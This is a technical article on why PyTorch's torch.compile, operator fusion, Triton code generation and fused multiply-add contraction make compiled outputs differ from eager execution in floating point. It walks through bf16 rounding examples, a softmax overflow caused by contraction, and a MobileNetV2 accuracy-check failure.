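# How operator fusion, Triton code generation and CUDA graphs change the floating-point outputs of neural networks

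## Floating-point rounding, eager execution and compilation

A neural network computes its output through a long series of additions, multiplications and other simple functions on arrays of numbers. PyTorch, a widely used Python library for building neural networks, has two main ways to run that series. In eager execution, PyTorch carries out each operation as soon as the Python program reaches it, normally by starting a separate kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU, the processor that does most of the arithmetic. Alternatively, PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, first collects the operations and writes new kernels for them, many of which do the work of several old ones. This merging is called operator fusion and is done for speed. *PyTorch 2* (Ansel, Yang et al., 2024), the paper that introduced torch.compile, reports an average speedup over eager execution of 2.27 times for inference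 (running a trained model) and 1.41 times for training, across more than 180 models on an NVIDIA A100 GPU.

The compiled program evaluates the same formula as the eager one, but their outputs often differ, usually in the last digits and sometimes by much more. This happens because computers store most numbers only approximately, and the two programs round at different points.

### Number formats and rounding

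A floating-point number has a sign, a significand and an exponent. The significand is a string of binary digits, which is multiplied by two raised to the exponent. NVIDIA's white paper on floating point gives the example of −192, which is −1.5 × 2⁷, so its sign is negative, its significand is 1.5 and its exponent is 7. Each format has a significand of fixed length, and that length, counted in significant bits, sets the format's precision.

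| Format | Significant bits | Gap between neighbouring numbers from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| fp64 | 53 | 2⁻⁵², about 0.0000000000000002 |
| fp32 | 24 | 2⁻²³, about 0.00000012 |
| fp16 | 11 | 2⁻¹⁰, about 0.001 |
| bf16 | 8 | 2⁻⁷, or 0.0078125 |

The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers is called the ulp (unit in the last place), and it doubles at every power of two. In bf16 the ulp is 2⁻⁷ between 1 and 2, 2⁻⁶ between 2 and 4, and 2 between 256 and 512, so bf16 cannot represent 257. Language models still use bf16 heavily because it takes half the memory of fp32 and covers almost the same range of magnitudes.

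A result that falls between two representable numbers must be rounded to one of them. IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic on CPUs and GPUs, provides several rounding rules, and the usual one is round to nearest. For instance, 2/3 has endless binary digits, and its nearest bf16 number is 0.66796875. Rounding to nearest gives an error of at most half an ulp. When a result lies exactly halfway, it goes to the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0, a rule called "ties to even". In bf16, 1.00390625 lies halfway between 1 and 1.0078125 and rounds down to 1, while 1.01171875 lies halfway between 1.0078125 and 1.015625 and rounds up to 1.015625.

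Floating-point addition is not associative because each step rounds. In bf16, (1 + 2⁻⁸) + 2⁻⁸ gives 1, because each addition lands halfway between 1 and the next bf16 value and rounds back to 1, whereas 1 + (2⁻⁸ + 2⁻⁸) gives 1.0078125.

For a given format and rounding rule, the IEEE 754 standard specifies the result of every addition, multiplication, division and square root to the last bit on any machine. NVIDIA gives an example in which adding three fp32 numbers in two different groupings produces two different sums, even though every operation complies with the standard. This guarantee does not cover functions such as the logarithm and the cosine, for which most mathematical libraries promise only a small error. So when an eager and a compiled program disagree without any fault in either, they performed different operations, performed them in a different order, or rounded in different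 places.

### A small expression in eager execution

One example is y = cos(log₂(x)) for an array x in bf16. It is short enough to trace through every step, though it has no particular use in a neural network.

In eager execution, PyTorch first starts a kernel for the logarithm. This kernel reads x from the GPU's main memory, computes the logarithm in fp32 in registers (small, fast stores next to the arithmetic units), rounds the result to bf16 and writes it to main memory as a new array. PyTorch then starts the cosine kernel, which reads the new array, computes the cosine, rounds it to bf16 and writes y. The expression uses two kernels, two reads and two writes, and every element is rounded to bf16 twice.

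RMSNorm, which rescales the numbers passing between layers in many language models, runs in eager bf16 as eight kernels, according to *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models* (2026): a conversion to fp32, a squaring, a mean, the addition of a small constant, a reciprocal square root, a multiplication, a conversion back to bf16 and a multiplication by a learned weight. Because the code explicitly converts to fp32, the kernels before the conversion back to bf16 write their results to memory in fp32. An eager kernel rounds to the format of its output array, which need not be bf16.

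Ansel and colleagues explain that an eager framework has access to only one operator at a time. It computes the logarithm without any information about the cosine that follows, so it can't avoid the unnecessary trip through memory between them. In exchange, users can stop, print and debug the program at any line, as in ordinary Python.

### The same expression through torch.compile

When the program first calls the function, the compiler's front end, TorchDynamo, reads the function's bytecode, the low-level instructions into which Python translates source code, and extracts the PyTorch operations into a graph. In the example, the graph has two nodes, a logarithm that feeds a cosine. If TorchDynamo reaches code it doesn't support, such as a call to an outside library, it ends the graph, Python runs that code, and TorchDynamo starts a new graph afterwards. These graph breaks can affect numerical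 results as well as speed. A kernel cannot span two graphs, so with an unsupported call between the logarithm and the cosine, the program would again round the intermediate array to bf16 and write it to memory. In tests by Ansel and colleagues, TorchDynamo avoided breaks entirely in 52 of the 74 models it could run from TorchBench, a collection of open-source models, in 41 of 46 from the Hugging Face library and in all 62 from the vision library TIMM.

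A component named AOTAutograd processes the graph next. For training, it adds the backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. It also breaks many operators down into simpler ones. In an example from Ansel and colleagues, the compiler rewrites log₂(x) as the natural logarithm of x times the constant 1.4426950408889634. This replaces the single operation used in eager execution with two others before any fusion takes place. Inductor, the default backend of torch.compile, used 191 such decompositions at the time of the paper.

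Inductor turns each operator into a recipe for computing one element of its output, and its scheduler then decides which recipes to fuse. The scheduler checks whether a fusion is legal and ranks the candidates by the type of fusion, the memory traffic it would save and how close together the operations were in the original graph, without considering rounding. In the example, the logarithm, the multiplication and the cosine all work element by element on arrays of the same shape, so they can share a kernel. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Saroufim, 2025) gives a similar example, in which fusing two consecutive cosines reduces two reads and two writes to one of each.

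For GPUs, Inductor writes most of its kernels in Triton, a programming language with its own compiler. The kernel for the example loads a block of elements, takes their logarithms, multiplies by the constant, takes the cosines and stores the results. The values in between are temporary variables that never reach main memory, and Inductor leaves them in fp32 even though the arrays at both ends are bf16. With x = 3 the consequence is easy to see:

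| | Eager | Fused |
|---|---|---|
| log₂(3) as the cosine receives it | 1.5859375 | 1.5849625 |
| Cosine before the final rounding | −0.0151406 | −0.0141657 |
| y in bf16 | −0.01513671875 | −0.01416015625 |

The two outputs differ by 16 ulps, or about 7 per cent. The input 3 makes the difference unusually large because its logarithm is close to π/2, where the cosine crosses zero and a small change in the argument causes a large relative change in the result. With x = 2, the logarithm is 1, which bf16 can represent exactly, and the two programs agree.

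Finally, the Triton compiler translates the kernel into machine code for the GPU. It has some freedom in choosing instructions, which can affect rounding again. For matrix multiplications and convolutions, Inductor instead calls a ready-made library or fills in a partly handwritten Triton template. It can also time several candidates on the machine and keep the fastest, which is called autotuning. If Inductor has no rule for compiling an operator, it uses the original PyTorch code. A compiled model therefore mixes new and original kernels, and only some of its arithmetic has changed.

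A CUDA graph is a recording of a sequence of GPU work, which the driver replays without running the Python code again. Inductor uses CUDA graphs in its "reduce-overhead" mode, and PyTorch can also use them with eager kernels.

### What PyTorch does and does not guarantee

PyTorch's developers have never promised that eager and compiled execution will give results that are equal in every bit. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) states that mathematically identical computations may give results that are not bitwise identical, and that results may also differ between releases, individual commits of the source code, and platforms. Such differences can occur even without a compiler. If an eager program multiplies two batches of matrices, the first product in the batch may differ slightly from the result of multiplying the first pair alone.

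Edward Yang, a core PyTorch developer who blogs as ezyang (2024), wrote that PyTorch's compiler "does not guarantee exact bitwise equivalence with eager code" and that its developers reserve the right to change the numerics for speed. In *State of torch.compile for training (August 2025)*, ezyang (2025) listed "NOT bitwise equivalent" among the properties that every user should know, and gave three causes.

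According to ezyang, the largest source of difference is that the compiler omits conversions. Between two eager bf16 operations, the value is converted to 16 bits and then back to 32 for the next computation. When the compiler fuses the two operations, it omits these conversions as redundant, as it did between the logarithm and the cosine above. A setting in Inductor restores them. The compiler may also swap one implementation of matrix multiplication for another, or change the order of a reduction, an operation such as a sum or a mean that combines many numbers into one. ezyang considers slight differences from reordering reductions unavoidable when a compiler is used.

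*Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) studies reinforcement learning for language models, where one piece of software generates text and a separate one recomputes the text's probabilities for training. It sorts the numerical differences between the two into three categories that overlap with Yang's causes: precision and conversions, choice of kernel, and reduction order. This problem involves two separately written codebases as well as a compiler, so the overlap suggests that any rewrite of a numerical program, including the kind torch.compile performs, is likely to change where rounding happens.

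The documentation for CANN, Huawei's software for its AI chips, makes the same point about a different fusion compiler. *Explanation of Automatic Fusion Module Precision Consistency* describes the mismatch with eager execution as an inherent limitation, not a bug that better engineering could remove. It makes an exception for operations that only move data, such as transposing, slicing or joining arrays, because they do no arithmetic and hence no rounding. Fused and eager versions of these operations can match exactly, but fusing them usually saves little time.

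### Mismatch, nondeterminism and bugs

People who find that a compiled model gives an unexpected number tend to run together three separate problems.

One is the mismatch between compiled and eager execution that the cosine example illustrates. Both programs in that example can be deterministic, meaning that each gives bitwise identical results when it runs again on the same input. For the input 3, the eager version returns −0.01513671875 every time, and the fused version always returns −0.01416015625.

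Eager PyTorch can be nondeterministic, meaning that the same program can give different results from run to run. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), which the developers still update, lists several sources. In the backward pass of FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the step in which a language model relates the words of a text to one another, many GPU threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish. The convolution library cuDNN has an optional feature that times several algorithms for each new array size and keeps the fastest, and timing noise can change which one is chosen on the next run. A PyTorch setting selects deterministic algorithms where they exist and raises an error for operations known to have none. This setting helps make results repeatable, but it does not guarantee that a compiled program will match an eager one.

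FlexAttention, PyTorch's compiled form of attention, needs certain settings to give the same bits on every run, which drisspg (2025) worked out while correcting earlier guidance. Fixed array sizes and the compiler's default mode are enough for the forward pass, but the backward pass also requires Inductor's deterministic setting.

torch.compile normally generates kernels on the machine where the model runs, so the same model may run different kernels on different machines. Huawei's *Explanation of Automatic Fusion Module Precision Consistency* separates two questions, whether the compiler produces the same kernel from the same model and settings, and whether that kernel gives the same output from the same input. Each kernel can give consistent outputs even if the compiler does not always produce the same kernel. ezyang warns that in large training runs every machine compiles for itself by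 default, so users have to make sure that the compiler makes the same decisions on all of them. A user in the forum thread *Inconsistent Results with torch.compile on Identical Environments and GPUs* describes a possible example. An image-generating model produced identical pictures on different machines in eager bf16, but not when compiled, even with the same random seed and software environment. Different kernels on different machines would explain this, but one forum report cannot establish the cause.

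Compiler bugs are distinct from rounding differences. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a correctness bug as one that makes a compiled model produce incorrect outputs without an exception, a crash or a warning. The most common type among the 116 bugs Li and colleagues studied involves operations that overwrite an array in place, often because the compiler fails to track which arrays share memory. A program with such a bug can compute with the wrong values, and changing where it rounds would not fix that. The distinction is less clear in practice. They excluded reports that PyTorch's developers had dismissed as expected behaviour, so the developers' judgement decided what counted as a bug in borderline cases.

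Most people use the size of a difference to judge whether it is a bug. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a comparison of AI chips from several makers, starts from the expectation that compiled and default outputs will agree apart from "very minor numerical discrepancies", and treats a substantial deviation as a possible fault in the vendor's compiler. In the forum thread *Torch.compile _softmax in MultiheadAttention does not return same value as eager*, a user asks whether a difference in an attention layer is expected or a bug. Someone replies that nobody guarantees bitwise identical outputs from different algorithms, and asks how large the error is. The user answers that it is "not so small". Size is a reasonable first filter, but it can mislead, because the fused cosine differs from the eager one by 7 per cent without any bug, and a real bug may change an output only slightly.

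### Eager execution as the reference

All of these comparisons use the eager output as the reference. Wen, Wang and Jiao (2026) do the same when they test the numerical agreement of Inductor's output in their survey, *Deep Learning Compilers*. This is practical because, as ezyang points out, people who compile a model to train it faster usually have an eager version that already works, so they can turn the compiler off and see whether an accuracy problem goes away. He adds that they can't do this when the model needs the compiler to run at all.

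Eager execution can be less accurate than a fused kernel, even when it serves as the baseline for comparison. In the cosine example the exact answer is about −0.0141657. The fused kernel returned the nearest bf16 number, and the eager program missed by 16 ulps. *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models* reports the same effect in a real layer. At the end of a fused RMSNorm, the program multiplies a normalised value by a weight and adds the result to a running total. PyTorch's eager kernels round the product to bf16 and then round the sum, while the fused kernel rounded only once, at the end. Of 75,776 elements, 18.4 per cent differed from the eager output by one ulp. The fused output matched a single-rounding reference calculation on every element, so all the disagreements at this step came from the extra rounding in eager execution.

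Compiled outputs are not always more accurate than eager ones. Huawei's engineers claim that their own compiler's precision is "no worse than Eager mode" because it keeps everything inside a fused kernel in fp32. Their argument concerns the upper limit on the accumulated error. An individual compiled output can still be less accurate, because two eager roundings sometimes cancel each other out. Extra precision between fused operations also doesn't determine which of two summation orders, or which of two matrix-multiplication routines, gives a result closer to the exact one.

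## Operator fusion and the intermediate roundings it removes

Fusing two operations usually removes the rounding between them, so the roundings removed from a compiled model depend on which operations the compiler puts in the same kernel.

### How compilers choose what to fuse

Inductor fuses elementwise operations with one another and with reductions, and according to ezyang it can also attach them to matrix multiplications. PyTorch's settings file for Inductor, *config.py*, sets the limits on fusion. A fused group can contain at most 64 graph nodes. By default, Inductor doesn't fuse operations that read no data in common, and it skips fusions that would save very little memory traffic.

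If several later operations need the same value, Inductor can either store it once or recalculate it in every kernel that uses it. It tends to store the value when the calculation reads more than four arrays or contains more than 30 operations. But changing these thresholds does not reliably preserve an intermediate rounding. In the forum thread *How to turn off inlining / force materialization in TorchInductor during torch.compile?*, a developer set both to zero to force intermediate results into memory, and Inductor still put sin(cos(x)) in a single kernel.

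When Inductor generates a matrix multiplication from a Triton template, it can time a version that includes the elementwise operations that follow against one that leaves them to a separate kernel, and keep the faster one. The timing then determines whether the program writes the product to memory in 16 bits before the next operation uses it.

XLA, the compiler used by Google's numerical library JAX, decides which operations to fuse by fixed rules rather than by search. Snider and Liang (2023), in *Operator Fusion in XLA*, found no description of these rules and worked them out from the source code. XLA merges an operation into the one that uses its result, unless the operation is on a list of "expensive" ones such as convolutions and sorts, or the merged kernel would exceed a hardware limit such as the shared memory available to a block of threads. It can also merge kernels that read the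 same input, and small independent kernels. A fused group cannot extend past a call to a ready-made library. XLA produced six fused kernels for a small simulation of a pole balanced on a cart. One boundary was a library routine for random numbers, and another was a concatenation whose result was used by more than one operation.

None of the fusion rules that Snider and Liang list concerns rounding, and the same is true of Inductor's rules. An edit to the model code that looks harmless, such as using an intermediate value a second time, can move a kernel boundary and so change where a value is rounded.

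### Precision inside a fused kernel

As a general rule, according to an April 2026 note by ezyang, PyTorch operators accumulate in fp32 and return output in the same format as the input unless the programmer requests another output format. An eager bf16 kernel therefore calculates in fp32 but still rounds its result to bf16.

A fused Triton kernel also converts its inputs to fp32 when it loads them and rounds to bf16 only when it stores a result. PyTorch enables this conversion by default, though it still labels the setting experimental.

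The fp32 operations also round, but with much smaller errors. Near 1, rounding to bf16 causes an error of up to 2⁻⁸, and rounding to fp32 causes an error of up to 2⁻²⁴, which is 65,536 times smaller. For fp16, the ratio is 8,192. Even 64 fp32 errors of that maximum size add up to only about a thousandth of the maximum bf16 error, although a later subtraction can magnify them.

Fusion can also prevent overflow in fp16, whose largest finite number is 65,504. Suppose a program squares 300 and divides the result by 300. In eager fp16, the square, 90,000, overflows to infinity and stays infinite after the division. A fused kernel keeps the square in fp32 and returns 300. PyTorch's documentation warns that finite inputs near the limits of a format may give a finite result on one backend and a non-finite one on another. bf16 rarely has this problem because its range is almost the same as fp32's.

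### Adding 2⁻⁸ to 1 twice

A bf16 array contains the number 1. A program adds 2⁻⁸ to it, adds 2⁻⁸ again and then subtracts 1. The exact answer is 2⁻⁷, or 0.0078125.

Adding 0.00390625 to 1 gives 1.00390625, the number that PyTorch's *precision tutorial* uses to demonstrate the limit of bf16. Eager execution rounds this sum to 1, so adding 0.00390625 again also gives 1 after rounding. The fused kernel keeps 1.00390625 in fp32, so the second addition gives 1.0078125, which bf16 can represent exactly.

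| Value after each step | Eager | Fused |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2⁻⁸ to 1 | 1 | 1.00390625 |
| Add 2⁻⁸ again | 1 | 1.0078125 |
| Subtract 1 | 0 | 0.0078125 |

After the two additions, the programs differ by one ulp, or about 0.8 per cent. After the subtraction, the eager result is 0, a relative error of 100 per cent. The subtraction is exact in both programs, but it removes the large part that the two values share and leaves only the part where they differ. This is called cancellation, and it is how a last-digit difference usually becomes a large relative one.

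The result also depends on where the compiler splits the operations into kernels. If it puts the first addition in one kernel and the other two operations in the next, the first kernel rounds its sum to 1 when it writes to memory. The next kernel adds 2⁻⁸ and subtracts 1 in fp32, and returns 2⁻⁸, or 0.00390625. The same three lines of code can therefore give 0, 0.00390625 or 0.0078125.

The gap can also grow without cancellation. In eager execution, repeatedly adding 2⁻⁸ to 1 leaves the total at 1, however many additions there are, but a single fused kernel that performed 64 of them would return 1.25.

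### Settings that keep or drop the roundings

Inductor's `emulate_precision_casts` setting restores the missing roundings. It makes a fused kernel convert each intermediate result to the 16-bit format and back to fp32 before continuing. In the example, the kernel would round 1.00390625 to 1 after each addition and return 0, as eager execution does. The operations still share one kernel and the value still doesn't travel through main memory, so the program keeps the main benefit of fusion but performs some extra conversions.

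The setting is off by default. In a code comment, PyTorch's developers recommend it for debugging and write that results without the extra roundings should "typically" be closer to an fp64 reference. Huawei's *Explanation of Automatic Fusion Module Precision Consistency* recommends it to users who need compiled results to match eager ones closely, but cautions that it does not remove differences caused by the order of additions in a reduction or the choice of matrix-multiplication algorithm.

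ezyang mentions an alternative, which is to change the eager program. If the model's code explicitly performs a series of operations in fp32, eager execution keeps the intermediate arrays in fp32 as well. That is slow in eager mode because the arrays take twice the memory, but the compiler can fuse the operations and avoid most of the cost. Both programs then round to 16 bits at the same places, and neither loses accuracy in between.

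Turning off XLA's corresponding setting, `xla_allow_excess_precision`, has roughly the same purpose as turning PyTorch's on. XLA's source code describes the setting as allowing the compiler to increase the output precision of floating-point operations. Where a program specifies a bf16 result that the next operation will convert back to fp32, XLA may pass on the fp32 value and skip both conversions. The setting doesn't require this, so XLA may still round at some of these places. The setting is already on by default in older XLA's *debug options flags*, and ezyang reports that JAX also enables it by default.

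Other compiler developers have been more cautious about removing such conversions. LLVM, the compiler framework Triton uses to produce machine code, carries out fp16 operations in fp32 on processors that lack fp16 arithmetic, so it narrows each result to fp16 and widens it again before the next operation. A 2025 change, LLVM's *[DAGCombiner] Eliminate fp casts if we have the right fast math flags*, removes these conversions only if the program has explicitly permitted looser arithmetic. *[MLIR][Transforms] add eliminate-explicit-rounding pass* proposed a similar step for MLIR, a toolkit for building compilers. The developer tested it on whole models, found the effect on precision "minimal and acceptable", and restricted it to bf16 and fp16 because those were the only formats tested.

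ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running trained models, once removed conversions from fp64 to fp32 and back as redundant. Its developers treated this as an error and corrected it in *Fix cast removal bug*, because the conversion to fp32 discards digits. The arithmetic is the same as in Inductor's case. A compiler's developers have to judge whether the programmer intended a rounding or it only results from how eager execution stores its arrays.

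### A failed accuracy check in MobileNetV2

PyTorch's developers routinely compile a collection of models and check their results against eager execution. In June 2026 they fixed a failure of this check in mobilenetv2_100, a small image-recognition network. The failure occurred during training on an AMD MI350X GPU with automatic mixed precision, which runs some operations in a 16-bit format and others in fp32. The network failed with fp16 but passed with bf16 and with fp32.

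The disagreement was in near-zero gradients of the batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel of an image and add a learned bias. PyTorch's *Enable emulate_precision_casts for mobilenetv2_100* gives the gradient of one such bias as an example. The program calculates it by summing the gradients at every position in the channel, across every image in the batch. If positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the total is close to zero, and small differences in the terms become large relative to it. This is the same effect as in the subtraction of 1 above, but with many more terms.

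The network passed with `emulate_precision_casts` on, and the developers confirmed this twice. The setting changes only the intermediate roundings, so their removal very probably caused the failure. The result doesn't show which gradient was more accurate, because the check measures agreement with eager execution. An earlier fix had addressed the same kind of failure in a vision transformer but left the fp16 case untested.

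The network failed the check in fp16 but passed in bf16, even though bf16 is less precise. One possible reason is fp16's narrower range. Its smallest positive number is about 0.00000006, so eager execution can round a tiny intermediate gradient to zero where a fused kernel keeps it. Another is that the check may have used a looser tolerance for bf16. PyTorch's developers did not say which reason applied.

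### One matrix product on three backends

Compilation steps other than fusion can also move a rounding. In 2025 a developer posted *Inconsistent precision between PyTorch's built-in backends for the same device* on PyTorch's developer forum, with a short program that multiplies bf16 matrices, specifies an fp32 result and adds a bf16 bias. The program calculates 224 dot products of eight pairs of numbers each. The developer ran it on a CPU in eager mode, through Inductor, and through `aot_eager`, a backend that captures and processes the graph as torch.compile does but then runs PyTorch's original kernels.

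In eager mode, PyTorch used a version of the multiplication that takes bf16 inputs and writes fp32 outputs without first rounding the product to bf16. With `aot_eager`, the captured graph contained an ordinary bf16 multiplication followed by a copy into an fp32 array, so the result was in fp32 as requested but had only bf16 precision. The developer suspected that graph capture did not treat the empty fp32 output array as a real input and therefore did not use the version that writes into it.

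Inductor's graph converts both inputs to fp32, multiplies their elements in pairs and sums the products. The developer classed this as fp32 arithmetic, along with eager mode. But the printed graph then rounds the sum to bf16 and copies it into the fp32 array before adding the bias, so as written it discards the same digits as the `aot_eager` version. Inductor may still remove that rounding later, because it omits this kind of conversion to bf16 and back to fp32 when it fuses operations.

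The classification "fp32 or bf16" is too coarse for this comparison. PyTorch's matrix multiplications on 16-bit inputs typically accumulate in fp32, so all three versions may well have summed the products in the same precision. They differ in the format of the total when the program adds the bias. If the total is 1.00390625 and the bias is −1, eager mode returns 0.00390625, and a program that rounds the total to bf16 returns 0. The `aot_eager` run contains this extra rounding without any fusion, which makes it useful for diagnosis. If a model's results already change under `aot_eager`, the cause lies in how the compiler captured and rewrote the graph, before Inductor generated any kernels.

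### Normalisation and residual additions in transformers

Transformers, the design behind most language models, contain many short chains of elementwise operations around large matrix products. A layer typically adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the next layer starts by normalising that total. Compilers often fuse the addition with the normalisation.

The fused kernel still has to write the sum to memory, because later layers will add to it. It rounds the stored copy to bf16, but it can use the fp32 sum in its register for the normalisation. Suppose one element of the residual stream is 256 and the layer adds 1. The exact sum, 257, rounds to 256 in bf16. Eager execution stores 256 and normalises 256, so the layer's contribution to this element is lost. The fused kernel also stores 256 but normalises 257. If both programs then divide by a root mean square of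 11, the eager result rounds to 23.25 in bf16 and the fused result to 23.375.

The fused value is more accurate, since 257/11 is about 23.364. But the fused program now has two versions of a single number in the source code, because the next layer works from 257 while the residual stream continues from 256.

A compiler can fuse these operations without changing their roundings. *Libtt* (Moritz and Dong, 2026) describes a compiler for Tenstorrent chips that fuses residual additions with RMSNorm, activation functions with the matrix products before them, and several steps that prepare the inputs of attention. The paper treats rounding as something fusion must preserve, and warns that removing an intermediate conversion or moving arithmetic to a different unit of the chip can change the result. Several of the fused kernels repeat every rounding of the original operations and match their results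 bit for bit. Inductor's developers could have done the same, but they preferred the extra precision and fewer conversions.

Newer fusions combine normalisation with a conversion to FP8, a group of 8-bit formats. Such a kernel finds the largest absolute value in a row or block and uses it to set the scale for all the numbers there. Moritz and Dong have such a kernel, and PyTorch has a setting, off by default, that lets Inductor fuse RMSNorm with the search for each block's largest value. If the kernel takes the largest value from fp32 numbers instead of rounded bf16 ones, the scale can change slightly, and some of the other numbers in the block may round to different FP8 values.

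### Whether fusion always improves accuracy

Huawei's engineers argue that fusion lowers the bound on accumulated error. Their argument is sound for a single fused chain of ordinary arithmetic, and the examples so far support it, but it has several exceptions outside such a chain.

Removing an intermediate rounding can increase the final error, because rounding errors from separate kernels can cancel. Suppose a program starts from 1 in bf16 and adds 0.75 ulps, then 0.625 ulps, then 0.375 ulps. The exact total is 1 plus 1.75 ulps, so the nearest bf16 number is 1 plus 2 ulps. Eager execution returns that number. It rounds 0.75 ulps up to 1 ulp after the first addition, 1.625 ulps up to 2 after the second, and 2.375 ulps down to 2 after the third. If the compiler fuses only the first two additions, their kernel computes 1 plus 1.375 ulps and rounds it to 1 plus 1 ulp. The last addition gives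 1 plus 1.375 ulps again, which also rounds to 1 plus 1 ulp. The final error is 0.75 ulps, compared with 0.25 ulps in eager execution.

Compilation can also add a rounding. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a bias, and eager PyTorch can do both in a single operation that rounds once. Inductor used to split some of these operations into a multiplication and a separate addition. This let it fuse the addition with whatever came next, but it meant rounding the product to 16 bits before adding the bias. By mid-2026 PyTorch had a setting, on by default, that keeps the multiplication and addition together for bf16 and fp16. PyTorch's developers note that turning it off may speed up some models but reduce accuracy.

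Keeping extra precision in an intermediate value can make the final result less precise when a program rounds on purpose. One technique for multiplying fp32 numbers on hardware that accepts only bf16 splits each number into a bf16 part and a remainder. For example, 1.00390625 splits into 1 and 0.00390625, which both fit in bf16. To find the remainder, the program converts the number to bf16 and back, then subtracts the result from the original. If a compiler removes those two conversions as redundant, the program subtracts the number from itself and gets a remainder of 0. The main part still becomes 1 when the program later stores it in bf16, so the 0.00390625 is lost.

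The same danger arises when a program needs two copies of a value to match. Suppose it adds 2⁻⁸ to every element of a bf16 array, finds the largest result and marks the elements equal to it. If the largest input is 1, eager execution rounds its sum to 1, which equals the maximum, and marks the element. A compiled program may write the maximum to memory as 1, then recalculate the sums in fp32 in a different kernel. It then compares 1.00390625 with 1 and leaves the largest element unmarked, even though each number is as accurate as its format allows.

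Training creates more chances for such a mismatch because torch.compile saves memory by storing only some values from the forward pass and recalculating others during the backward pass. *Explanation of Automatic Fusion Module Precision Consistency* lists this among the reasons that compiled and eager results differ. A recalculated value may skip the rounding that a stored bf16 value has gone through, so the backward pass may use a slightly different number from the one that produced the model's output.

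Most models contain no exact comparisons or deliberate splits, and removing intermediate roundings usually brings their output slightly closer to the exact answer. The exceptions can be serious. The next section describes a softmax that fails because of inconsistent rounding, and a precision mismatch in code compiled with XLA contributed to a production incident with a language model.

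## Multiply-add, division and math functions in generated Triton kernels

A Triton kernel can give different results from an eager one even when both calculate in fp32, because their instructions can round differently. The Triton compiler turns each expression into PTX, an assembly-like language for NVIDIA GPUs, and NVIDIA's assembler turns the PTX into machine instructions. A different compiler, NVIDIA's nvcc, compiled most of the kernels that eager PyTorch uses on these GPUs, and it may have chosen different instructions for the same expression.

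### Contraction into a fused multiply-add

A GPU can calculate x × y + z with a multiplication and an addition, rounding after each, or with a fused multiply-add (FMA), which keeps the exact product and rounds only the final sum. Replacing the two instructions with one FMA is called "contraction". It is separate from operator fusion because it happens within a single kernel, and eager kernels contain FMAs too.

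If a = 1 + 2⁻¹² in fp32, its exact square is 1 + 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻²⁴. The fp32 numbers between 1 and 2 are 2⁻²³ apart, so the square lies halfway between two of them, and round-to-nearest-even rounds it down to 1 + 2⁻¹¹.

| Calculation of a × a − a × a | Result |
|---|---|
| Round both products, then subtract | 0 |
| fma(a, a, −(1 + 2⁻¹¹)) | 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006 |

The source code subtracts a number from itself, but the FMA returns the exact difference between a² and its rounded value, 1 + 2⁻¹¹. Numerical programmers sometimes use an FMA this way on purpose to recover the rounding error of a product.

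With two products, the compiler also has to choose which one goes into the FMA. Suppose a program calculates the square root of a × a − b × b, with a = b = 1 + 2⁻¹². The difference is 2⁻²⁴ if the FMA takes the first product and −2⁻²⁴ if it takes the second, so the square root is either 2⁻¹² (about 0.00024) or NaN. Eager execution returns 0 because it runs the multiplications and the subtraction as separate kernels.

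### How contraction breaks softmax

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. To prevent overflow, programs first subtract the largest score from every score. The largest exponential is then e⁰, or 1, and the others are smaller. This works only if the largest score minus itself is 0.

A post on PyTorch's developer forum, *FMAs (and softmax (and floating point)) considered harmful*, reduces the problem to a two-line function that stores x × scale and then returns exp(stored value − x × scale). Eager execution returns 1, and the compiled function returns infinity.

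The compiled kernel contracts the second multiplication with the subtraction, so it subtracts the exact product from the rounded one. The leftover is the rounding error of the product, which grows with the product's size. Near 10¹⁰, neighbouring fp32 numbers are 1,024 apart, so the leftover can reach 512, and the exponential overflows fp32 above about 88.7. Three inputs that are almost the same show how erratic the result becomes:

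| x and scale | Exact product | Rounded to fp32 | Rounded minus exact | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,001 | 10,000,200,001 | 10,000,199,680 | −321 | 0 |
| 100,003 | 10,000,600,009 | 10,000,600,064 | 55 | about 7.7 × 10²³ |
| 100,005 | 10,001,000,025 | 10,001,000,448 | 423 | infinity |

The correct answer is 1 in every row.

Scores in a working model are usually much smaller. For a product near 20, the leftover is at most about 0.000001, which changes the exponential in the sixth decimal place. The leftover can cause an overflow only if the product exceeds 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) in magnitude. Masking can produce products this large, because some attention code assigns a huge negative score to positions the model must ignore. If every position in a row has such a score, the row's largest score is also a huge negative number.

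Modular, the company that develops the Mojo programming language, describes the same problem in the documentation of its attention kernels. The FMA multiplies a score by the scale and subtracts a scaled maximum that has already been rounded, so the result for the largest score may not be 0. Modular avoids this by subtracting the unscaled maximum first and then multiplying the difference by the scale. The largest score and the maximum are then the same stored number, so their difference is exactly 0 with or without an FMA. This version needs a subtraction and a multiplication for each element instead of one FMA.

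### Rematerialisation

Inductor often recalculates values that take little compute, such as the scaled scores in a softmax, in a second kernel. This is called rematerialisation. If the program instead stored the scaled scores, found their maximum and subtracted it from the stored scores, the subtraction would be safe from contraction because it would have no multiplication next to it.

The forum post attributes a second failure to this behavior. The program divides one array by another and applies a hand-written softmax to the quotients. Inductor replaces reductions of fewer than eight elements with a plain series of operations. It did this for the maximum and the sum, so it could not fuse them with the final division. It then recalculated the quotients, the subtraction and the exponentials in the second kernel. The post also describes the recalculation as wasteful, because both kernels have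 to load both inputs.

The first kernel rounded the quotients and stored their maximum. In the second kernel, the compiler replaced the division with multiplication by the reciprocal and combined it with the subtraction into a fused multiply-add. For the largest element, the kernel therefore subtracted the rounded maximum from an unrounded product and produced a nonzero result.

This failure requires both rematerialisation and contraction. If Inductor had stored the quotients, the second kernel would have subtracted a number from itself. If the compiler had not contracted the operations, the second kernel could have recomputed the same rounded quotient as the first.

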